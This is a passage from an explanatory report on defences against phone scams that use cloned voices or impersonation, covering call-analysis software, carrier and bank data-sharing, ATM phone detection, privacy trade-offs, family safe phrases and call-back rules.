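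Kidnapping calls give the software the least dialogue to analyse, averaging three scammer turns, half as many as the other calls. In one example, the caller says a gang abroad is holding the victim's son, and in his second turn he tells the victim to transfer the money at once. At that turn, the small model that used tactic labels as well as the words put the risk of a money demand at 0.04, while the version that used only the words put it at 0.66. Lee and colleagues attribute the low score to the caller skipping the usual build-up. By the next turn, the model with tactic labels had reached 0.93. A delay of one turn would hardly matter in a call as long as Deborah Del Mastro's.

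The example also shows a problem with the labels. The caller had already demanded a million yuan in his first turn, but the labelling models classed that turn as building trust. Neither version of the software reacted to the demand. In a sample that two people checked, the labelling models agreed with only 55% of the human judgements that a turn asked for money. Some of the benchmark's "early" warnings may therefore come after the real demand.

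The small model with tactic labels gave at least one turn's warning in 24 of the 27 test calls that went straight to money, judging by the benchmark's own labels. Lee and colleagues had set the threshold so that the model would raise false alarms on at most 10% of the calls with no money demand. But those calls were also scams. The benchmark contains no innocent calls, so we can't tell how often the software would interrupt a genuine one, such as a daughter calling because she needs money.

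### Do warnings make people more suspicious?

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) trained models on 571 real Korean calls from fake prosecutors to predict what the scammer would say next. If Helen's phone shows a warning that the caller is about to ask for her bank balance, and then he does, she has evidence that he is following a script. Moses Harmon's bank manager did something similar by telling him about another customer's scam.

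The best model classified 98% of conversations correctly, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, and raised false alarms in 1% of all conversations, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. The test was fairly demanding because the innocent conversations involved real police officers issuing a summons.

Kim and colleagues then played a staged prosecutor scam to 90 people aged 20 to 59, in three groups of 30. The call had 40 lines in five stages. After each stage, people rated the caller from 1 (certainly an investigator) to 7 (certainly a scammer). One group saw no warnings, another saw a single warning at stage 4, and the third saw predictions of the caller's next lines throughout, with an alarm tone and the police logo.

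| Stage | No warning | One warning, at stage 4 | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller describes a case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. He links the listener to it | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. He sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. He asks about bank accounts | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. He threatens a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The three groups differed significantly only at stages 4 and 5. Kim and colleagues conclude that a single warning makes no significant difference, but they averaged suspicion over all five stages, and the single-warning group had seen no warning during the first three. Over those three stages, that group and the group without warnings both averaged 4.7. Over the last two, the single-warning group averaged 5.8 and the group without warnings averaged 4.8. A simple test on the published stage 5 figures suggests that chance alone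 would produce a gap as large as the one at that stage only about 2% of the time.

One well-timed warning may therefore work almost as well as a running commentary, and people would probably tire of it less quickly. The researchers also gave the predictions an unfair advantage by showing only ones they had judged accurate.

The experiment measured listeners' suspicion, not whether they paid, and they knew from the start that the call might be a scam. Their average anxiety stayed slightly below the middle of the scale. Helen would be far more anxious, and with the phone at her ear she might not see a warning.

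### What have phone companies found on real calls?

Google has built scam detection into its Phone and Messages apps, but South Korean carriers have published more figures. KT launched its call analysis in January 2025 and reported 90.3% accuracy among 1,528 cases it could verify, according to Commsrisk, a telecoms news site. Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection* reports that KT analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and put its accuracy at 91.6%. Accuracy figures like these can be high even if the app misses many scams, because a company can most easily verify the calls it flagged.

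KT's early estimate was that it had prevented ₩16 billion in losses, based on the national average loss of ₩41 million per case, according to Asia Business Daily. That implies about 390 people would otherwise have lost the average amount. The estimate for the first half of 2025 was ₩71 billion. KT also admitted to false alarms on calls about bills and debt collection. These will be hard to eliminate because debt collectors, like scammers, demand money and may threaten consequences.

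Hyogo Prefectural Police in Japan and a technology company tested a detector at 13 public events, using staged calls in which the caller posed as a police officer. The detector's accuracy was 90.2% and its false-detection rate was 3.5%. If that false-detection rate held in daily life, someone who took 100 innocent calls a month would get three or four false warnings, and many people would soon ignore them.

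SK Telecom reduces the problem by not analysing calls from saved contacts or registered businesses, according to Financial News (2025). This also spares families from having software listen to their calls. But Helen's caller faked Anna's number, so software with this rule could ignore his call. It would be safer to exempt a saved contact only when the carrier has confirmed that the call comes from that number.

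LG Uplus, a third Korean carrier, alerted about 3,000 subscribers in the first four weeks of its service, according to *device vishing and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. Company staff also go with Seoul police to visit potential victims and check their phones for malicious apps. A visit costs far more than an alert, but a caller will find it harder to persuade a victim to ignore a police officer who is there in person.

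### Can software recognise a cloned voice?

A synthetic-voice detector learns from examples of real and artificial speech to spot small irregularities in pitch, timing and frequency that people may not hear. A new voice generator may produce different irregularities from the ones the detector learned, and a phone line removes some of the audio detail that contains them. Bhatti and colleagues cite research showing that automated detectors have some of the same weaknesses as human listeners.

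In *CALLSHIELD*, Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested how well a faint digital signal hidden in phone-quality speech survives distortion. With the signal at full strength, their software read 98% of its bits correctly in clean audio, but only a little over 90% under some common phone distortions. The traces that a cloning tool leaves by accident probably survive less well, because the researchers designed their signal to withstand distortion.

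KT has added a synthetic-voice detector to its scam app, and GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) describes LG Uplus software that detects synthetic voices on the phone itself. KT's 91.6% figure covers scam calls in general, so it doesn't measure how often the app catches a cloned voice. KT says the technology proved reliable in a health insurer's voice-login system, but people logging in speak calmly and want the system to recognise them. A fair test for coercive fraud would use real phone lines, crying voices, clips of a few seconds and voice generators released after the detector was trained.

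Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would have limited value against scams. It would flag legitimate calls, because companies use synthetic voices for appointment reminders and some people who can't speak use them to make calls. It would also miss scams in which a human accomplice does the crying.

Software can also check whether the caller sounds like a known criminal. KT has added speaker recognition to its app, and SK Telecom was planning to detect scammers' voices, according to Asia Business Daily. This might detect the man who takes over from "Anna", no matter how good the clone was, if the police have a recording of him and he isn't disguising his voice.

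Rabhi and colleagues designed their hidden signal so that verifying a caller wouldn't depend on detectors keeping up with voice clones. Anna's phone and Helen's phone would share a secret key in advance. During a call, Helen's phone would send a challenge hidden in the sound, and Anna's phone would use the key to answer it. In tests, this succeeded 99.2% of the time on clean audio and over 95% under common distortions, and no attacker without the key passed. But it took 63 seconds on average, which is longer than a kidnapper lets the hostage talk. A missing answer would also be weak evidence of a scam, because the real Anna couldn't give one from a borrowed phone.

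### Telling the bank about the call

A bank can learn something useful without knowing what anyone said. Scam Signal, which British banks and mobile carriers launched in November 2024, would work roughly like this for Helen:

1. She enters the £5,000 payment in her app.
2. Her bank sends a query about her mobile number to her carrier.
3. The carrier checks live network data for patterns that often accompany scam payments, such as a long call still in progress.
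4. The carrier sends the result back to the bank.
5. The bank adds it to the payment's risk score and decides whether to let the payment through, ask questions or hold it.

A cloned voice doesn't affect any of these steps, and Helen can't hide the call by telling the bank the money is for a kitchen.

GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) reports that three of the four main carriers, covering 85% of mobile users, were supplying the data by December 2025. It also cites improved detection rates of "up to 40%" and a false-positive rate of 3:1. GSMA's *Vodafone implements scam signal API* (2025) reports that detection improved by 30% in three months at one British bank. JT, which sells the service, adds in *Stopping fraud with Mobile Intelligence* that false positives fell by 55% and fraud losses by 44%.

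All these figures come from organisations that sell or promote Scam Signal, and they are hard to interpret. If a bank was catching half of all scams, a 40% improvement could mean that it now catches 70% of them or, if the improvement is in percentage points, 90%. The 3:1 ratio presumably means that the bank interrupts three genuine payments for each scam it catches. That would be far fewer than the 259 in the earlier example with a 1% false-alarm rate, and would easily justify holding the payments. But any bank can achieve a low ratio by flagging only the most obvious scams, so the ratio means little unless we also know what share of scams the bank catches.

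Banks could check whether scam losses fell faster among customers whose carriers supply the signal than among the 15% of mobile users outside the scheme. The difference would be much better evidence than JT's 44%, because losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff were already falling.

South Korean phone carriers and banks are combining their data. SK Telecom and the bank IBK stopped 26 scams in a two-week test, according to Asia Business Daily's *Preventing 26 Cases of Voice Phishing*. KT announced a link with K-Bank that goes further by passing on the result of the call analysis and letting the bank suspend withdrawals. For someone like Helen, suspending withdrawals is more promising than a warning, since it doesn't require her to notice or believe anything. But false alarms would also do more harm. For example, they could stop a customer from paying a legitimate debt collector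 while she is on the phone with him.

Data from carriers also has gaps. A carrier can't recognise a call made through a messaging app, which is how many scammers posing as police keep control of their victims. It will also find no call in progress if the scammer lets the victim hang up and pay later.

#### Warnings from the phone itself

A phone can detect warning signs of a scam without listening to the call. Android shows a warning when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number. The warning has a button that ends the call and the screen sharing, and the user must wait 30 seconds to continue, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. Monzo, NatWest and Revolut took part in the first British pilot. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025)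 repeats Google's statement that the pilot helped thousands of users, but some of them may have seen the warning and carried on.

The warning is aimed at scammers who pose as bank staff, as is the notice in one British bank's app that shows whether the bank is really calling. The warning wouldn't appear for Helen, because she isn't sharing her screen and her phone shows the caller as a saved contact.

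### Cash machines that look for phones

Refund fraudsters in Japan talk their victims through transfers at cash machines by phone, so banks there are trying to detect customers who are on a call. Japan Post Bank's *AI画像分析を活用した特殊詐欺被害防止対策の全国展開について* (2024) describes a trial from February to November 2023 in which software analysed camera images. If it detected someone making a call, a screen showed a warning and an alarm sounded. Staff checked the images and retrained the software on its mistakes until it detected about 85% of calls.

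The bank said it still needed to get more customers to notice the warning. For the national launch, it replaced the still picture and electronic tone with a video of a celebrity telling customers that the call was a scam and that they should hang up.

Since January 2026 Japan Post Bank has also been able to stop the transaction, according to its *AI画像分析を活用した特殊詐欺被害防止対策の強化について* (2025). Gamagori Shinkin Bank, which is smaller, has gone further. Its machines automatically cancel a transfer when the camera detects phone use, according to its *ATM 内蔵カメラを利用した AI 画像検知による特殊詐欺防止の取組みについて* (2026). Cancelling works even if the customer ignores the screen, and it is a fairly minor inconvenience for honest customers, who can finish their call and start again. A fraudster can tell the victim to hang up and try again, but then he can no longer guide her through the buttons.

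Osaka has banned people aged 65 and over from using a cash machine while on the phone. The law also urges businesses to work towards machines that detect calls, according to The Star's *No phones at ATM for seniors* (2025). Sakai City's *指向性スピーカーを使用した ATM特殊詐欺対策について* (2026) describes speakers that farm cooperatives in Osaka are trying. The speakers emit ultrasound when someone stands at the machine, so that the person on the other end of the call hears noise or broken speech. The cooperatives planned to fit them to about 300 machines by September 2026. Unlike a camera, the speakers might work even when the phone is in a bag, but the victim may still be able to hear the caller's instructions.

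None of these banks has published how much less its customers lost. Refund fraud rose sharply in Tokyo, but that doesn't show whether the machines work, because the rise might have been larger without them.

### Who else hears the call?

Many people would object to software that listens to every call to catch a rare scam. They may be discussing an illness or talking to a lawyer, and the other person hasn't agreed to be monitored.

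The privacy risk depends heavily on where the analysis runs. If it runs on a company's servers, the company receives private conversations, and a hacker or a government might get them too. Small models can run on the phone, so the conversation never has to leave it, which is one reason Sim and Kim used one. Bhatti and colleagues note that users often misunderstand such tools, so some may still believe that somebody is recording them.

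Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the phone labels the caller's tactics, such as applying pressure, and sends a server only the labels, not the caller's words. In their tests, the score for predicting a money demand fell from 0.60 to 0.08 without the words, or to 0.21 with a better design. Processing the whole call on the phone protects privacy at least as well and keeps the words available for prediction.

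Recognising individual speakers raises a separate concern because the software has to store or compare people's voices. KT needed approval from South Korea's privacy regulator before launching that feature, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Announces 1 Trillion Won Investment*. Kim and colleagues argue that existing laws would stop police and carriers from using scam detection for surveillance. Those laws protect people only as far as they are enforced, and a future government could change them.

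*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* recommends that people be able to choose whether to turn the software on, know which AI system is listening and watch what it does. It also suggests that regulators could obtain activity logs to investigate intrusive or mistaken warnings. These logs would contain information about people's calls, so they should hold as little as possible, such as only the time and type of each warning.

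A log could also hurt a victim like Helen, because her bank might cite a warning she ignored as evidence of gross negligence. People would have good reason to leave the software off if its records could cost them a refund.

Scammers can also order their victims to switch the software off. The app that Kim and colleagues designed lets users stop the analysis instantly, which is good for privacy but leaves them open to this pressure. One solution is to let people turn the software off at any time but keep it running until the current call ends. Someone who wants to speak privately could hang up and ring back, but Helen's caller can't let her do that.

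## Do family passwords and call-backs work?

Helen could also have checked the caller herself, without software. If she and Anna had agreed on a secret phrase, Helen could have asked for it as soon as she heard the crying.

### Where did the advice come from?

The idea of a family password is older than voice cloning. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* links it to the code words some parents agree with their children for school pick-up. An undated leaflet from Saitama Prefectural Police in Japan recommends a family password against ordinary phone fraud. Kowatek's *Your AI clone could target your family, but there’s a simple defense*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, traces its use against AI fakes to a tweet of 27 March 2023.

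Starling, an app-based British bank, launched a campaign for "safe phrases" in September 2024. The FBI followed in December with *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), which advises families to create a secret word or phrase. The notice also tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, which is much weaker advice because listeners in experiments often mistook voice clones for real people.

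Starling promoted its campaign with a survey of more than 3,000 adults. CNN (2024) reported that over a quarter had been targeted by a voice-cloning scam in the past year, but The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* says, more carefully, that they believed they might have been. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* says the bank's own customers haven't reported voice cloning as an issue. The survey is probably a better measure of how many people have had an odd call than of how many have heard a cloned voice.

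### What does the right word prove?

A caller who gives the right password has shown only that they know it. Anyone who overheard it could repeat it, and Anna could say it with a real kidnapper beside her. She might also forget it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the call is a scam.

Suppose that one in ten urgent requests for money from a "relative" is fake, that the real relative remembers the phrase 80% of the time, and that a scammer knows it 1% of the time. If the caller gives the right phrase, the chance that the request is fake falls from 10% to about 0.1%. If the caller gets it wrong, the chance rises to only 35%, so the caller is still more likely to be the real relative. Helen should therefore treat a wrong answer as a reason to stop and reach Anna some other way. Starling similarly advises people to end the call, not pay, and contact the person on another platform.

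### Do families with a phrase lose less?

No trial or field study seems to show whether family passwords and call-backs work. The nearest experiment is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which staged scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. The calls came from the familiar person's number, in a clone of their voice, and recipients found them highly persuasive. Participants thought codewords were the only immediate defence, but the researchers didn't test any.

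In a September 2025 survey of 1,988 Australians, 74% said they should set up a safe word and 20% said they had, according to CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026). A New Zealand bank surveyed 1,070 people the same month and found that 7% had one, according to Scoop's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour* (2025). Much of this gap may come from how the banks asked the question, because the two countries are similar.

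Code words may be more common in some groups. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an American residential complex. Many said they already shared code words with relatives and thought this was strong protection, but LaRubbio and colleagues point out that people must first recognise a call as suspicious. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and partially sighted people, one participant's family agreed on code words after scammers made fake emergency calls to older people she knew. Code words are especially useful to someone who can't check a face on a video call.

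Japanese police surveys suggest that people struggle to recognise a scam call even when they know about the scam. Aichi Prefectural Police (2022) found that 92.5% of people who lost money to a fake relative already knew about the trick. Yamanashi Prefectural Police (2024) surveyed all 65 of the prefecture's phone-scam victims in 2023, and 77% said the possibility of a scam hadn't crossed their minds during the call. The other 23% had considered it a little. Half of the victims had never discussed such scams with their families.

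### How many scams could a phrase stop?

Consider only people who would otherwise pay someone posing as a relative. The share of these scams that a phrase stops is:

share with a phrase × chance of asking for it × chance of remembering it × chance of acting on a wrong answer

Each chance applies only to people who got past the previous step. The table's starting case uses the Australian figure for the first factor. For the second, it uses 25% because about that share of victims in the Yamanashi survey had any doubts. The survey fits fairly well because it covers people who did pay, though it includes other kinds of phone scam. The last two factors are guesses.

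| Assumptions | Have a phrase | Ask | Remember | Act | Scams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 25% | 70% | 80% | 2.8% |
| New Zealand's share with a phrase | 7% | 25% | 70% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Everyone has a phrase | 100% | 25% | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| Everyone with a phrase asks for it | 20% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 11% |
| Everyone who asks remembers it | 20% | 25% | 100% | 80% | 4.0% |
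| Everyone acts on a wrong answer | 20% | 25% | 70% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Everyone has a phrase and asks for it | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 56% |

The main limit on a national campaign for family passwords is how few families have one. In families that do, the main limit is whether anybody thinks to ask for it. Families could make a habit of asking whenever they get an unexpected request for money, so that nobody has to become suspicious first. Dan Woods, a security executive quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?*, rehearsed a code word with his daughters.

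Remembering the phrase may matter less than the formula implies. If Helen has forgotten the phrase, she can still ask for it, and the caller, who doesn't know she has forgotten, may stall or hang up. Starling suggests a short phrase and a mnemonic, and allows a paper copy kept in a safe place. It also recommends changing the phrase occasionally, which makes it harder to remember. A family that has kept its phrase private might do better to keep using the same one.

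It is also hard to estimate how likely people are to stop when a caller gives the wrong answer. In Starling's survey, 8% said they would send a friend or relative whatever they asked for, even if the call seemed strange. Respondents weren't frightened when they answered, so the share who would stop during a real call may be lower than the remaining 92%. Many victims go ahead despite having doubts, according to CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals*.

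A trial that measured losses would have to be very large. Suppose one customer in 1,000 loses money each year to a scammer posing as a relative, and a bank's campaign raises the share of customers with a family phrase from 20% to 50%. If a phrase stops 14% of scams in families that have one, losses would fall by only about 4%, and the bank would need more than eight million customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A trial using staged calls would be far more practical. Researchers could recruit a few hundred families who agree to receive a test call at some point within a year, ask a random half to choose a phrase, and record how many people use it during the call.

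### How can a caller get around the phrase?

A fake kidnapper can say that Anna can't give the phrase because she is hurt or gagged. Helen could ask him to get it from her, and a real kidnapper who wanted his money would have some reason to do so. A refusal would be a sign of a hoax, but Helen may be too afraid of angering him to ask, or to rely on that sign if he refuses.

A second person, such as a supposed lawyer, can also take over before anyone asks for the phrase. Helen shares no secret with the "lawyer", and if she asks him to get the phrase from Anna, he can say that Anna is in surgery or that the police have taken her phone.

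In a case described by the BBC (2026), a woman thought she heard her son John on the phone before a stranger took over the call. The man spent 20 minutes threatening to kill John unless she brought $7,500 to a Walmart car park. The scam ended when John's brother reached him at a football game. A family password might have helped at the start of the call, but once the stranger was talking, someone else with a phone had to find out that John was safe.

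Criminals may learn the phrase too. If Helen sends it by text, anyone who breaks into her messages can find it. A scammer could also call Anna, imitating Helen's voice, and ask for a reminder of "our word". The person being asked for money should therefore ask for the phrase and never say it first. Age UK's *AI scams* advises people not to share it by text or online, and Starling tells them to change it immediately if they think someone else knows it.

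#### Strangers who pose as police

A family password can't expose a fake police officer, because a real officer wouldn't know it either. Nor can it expose the scammers described in a recent FBI notice, who pose as FBI staff handling fraud complaints and target people who have already been scammed. To check such a caller, Helen would have to hang up and call the police or the FBI on a number she had found herself.

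Banks can build their own check because they already have a secure connection to the customer's phone. CommBank's CallerCheck lets a customer ask someone claiming to be from the bank to trigger a security message in her app. An impostor can't do this, but the check works only if the customer asks for it. CommBank gives no figures on how much fraud CallerCheck has stopped.

### Is it better to ring back?

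Helen can ring Anna on her usual number without having planned anything. Suppose again that 25% of victims think of doing this. If 60% of those manage to make the call, relatives answer 70% of the time, and 95% of victims then believe them, ringing back stops 10% of scams. That is more than three times the 2.8% for phrases, because nearly everyone already has their relatives' numbers. But in families that have a phrase, the phrase stops 14%, so it is worth having both.

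A family password is most useful when the relative doesn't answer a call-back. Some people in LaRubbio's focus groups thought calling back wouldn't help if they couldn't reach their relatives straight away.

Many scam texts begin with a version of "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone", which makes ringing the old number seem pointless. But if the message is a scam, the real son or daughter still has their phone and can answer it. CommBank's *Aussies are learning what could help protect them from scams* sensibly recommends trying the saved number first, no matter what the message says. thinkbroadband's *How to spot a scam?* (2025) suggests replying to ask for the secret word.

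Anna's workplace, a flatmate or a sibling may be easier to reach, as in John's case. A written reply is weaker evidence than a conversation, because a criminal who has taken over Anna's account could have sent it.

Any of these checks would involve another person, but few victims speak to anyone. Nara Prefectural Police (2023) found that 93% of 149 victims had consulted nobody, compared with 44% of 1,472 people who avoided losing money. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of talking to someone, because the police found the second group among people who had come to them for advice. Telling people to ring someone "if in doubt" won't reach victims who see no need for help. In CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026), a third of the victims who had spoken to nobody said they hadn't thought it necessary, and 31% had believed they could handle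 the situation themselves.

#### Questions only Anna could answer

Helen can ask the caller a personal question without preparing anything in advance or hanging up. One woman in LaRubbio's focus groups asked a caller posing as her grandson for his name. When he replied that she ought to know it, she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

Her question worked, but a bolder caller who knew the names could have guessed, with a one-in-three chance of being right, and names are often easy to find online. Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* suggests that the details of a shared memory are safer. "What went wrong on the ferry to Mull?" is better than "What was our dog called?", unless somebody posted about the ferry. Helen also has to avoid questions that give the answer away, such as "Is this about the car?", because the caller can just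 say yes.

### Can the phones check each other?

CallShield, the hidden-signal system Rabhi and colleagues designed, verifies a caller much as a phrase does, but Helen doesn't have to remember to ask for it. Anna's phone sends a short starting signal, and Helen's phone replies with a random number. Anna's phone calculates a code from that number and their shared secret key. Helen's phone does the same calculation and confirms the caller if the codes match.

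The random number changes with every call, so a criminal who records one exchange can't reuse it, whereas anyone who hears a spoken phrase once can repeat it.

The check takes about a minute because the hidden signal carries only 25 bits a second. The random number and the code are 128 bits each, but error correction brings each to 511 bits, so sending both takes about 41 seconds.

The 99.2% success rate that Rabhi and colleagues reported for clean audio included retries with a stronger signal. Only 86% of checks succeeded at the first attempt. When the researchers removed the high and low frequencies from part of the sound, 62% succeeded at the first attempt and 95% after two retries. Many failures occurred during silences, long low vowels and steady background noise, so a crying relative might be harder to confirm. The tests used recorded conversations and a simulated phone line, so results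 could be worse on real networks.

Even a perfect version would identify Anna's phone, not Anna, so a thief who had unlocked it would pass. Both people also have to set up CallShield first, the same requirement that most limits phrases. It would be much more useful if phone makers built it in and created a key whenever two relatives saved each other as contacts. Helen's phone could then show a warning when a call from "Anna" failed the check.

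### Call-back rules in companies

A frightened parent may forget to call back, but a company can require its staff to do so. Before paying a new account, an employee phones the supplier or manager on a number already in the company's records. Xavier argues that firms should treat any voice or video as potentially fake until they have verified it another way.

*Generative AI Misuse* (2024) describes a finance worker who sent $25 million to scammers after a video call in which they used AI to impersonate several of the worker's colleagues. Seeing several colleagues wasn't enough because all the apparent confirmation came through one channel, which the scammers controlled. Calling any one of those colleagues on their usual number would probably have exposed the fraud.

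Many small firms don't regularly check payment details. In CommBank's survey, 55% of small-business owners said they had cross-checked a supplier's payment details in the past six months, and 48% said they verified suspicious information. The bank doesn't report whether those firms lost less to fraud. Even if they lost less, the checks may not be the reason, because firms that check suppliers may also be more careful in other ways.

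A company can enforce the call-back rule through its payment software, which could block payments to a new account until a second employee has logged the call. The check then happens even when nobody is suspicious. But an employee might call the number on the fake invoice, or someone impersonating the chief executive might order her to skip the call because the deal is urgent and secret. The software should therefore take the number from the company's existing records, and the rule should apply to the real chief executive too.
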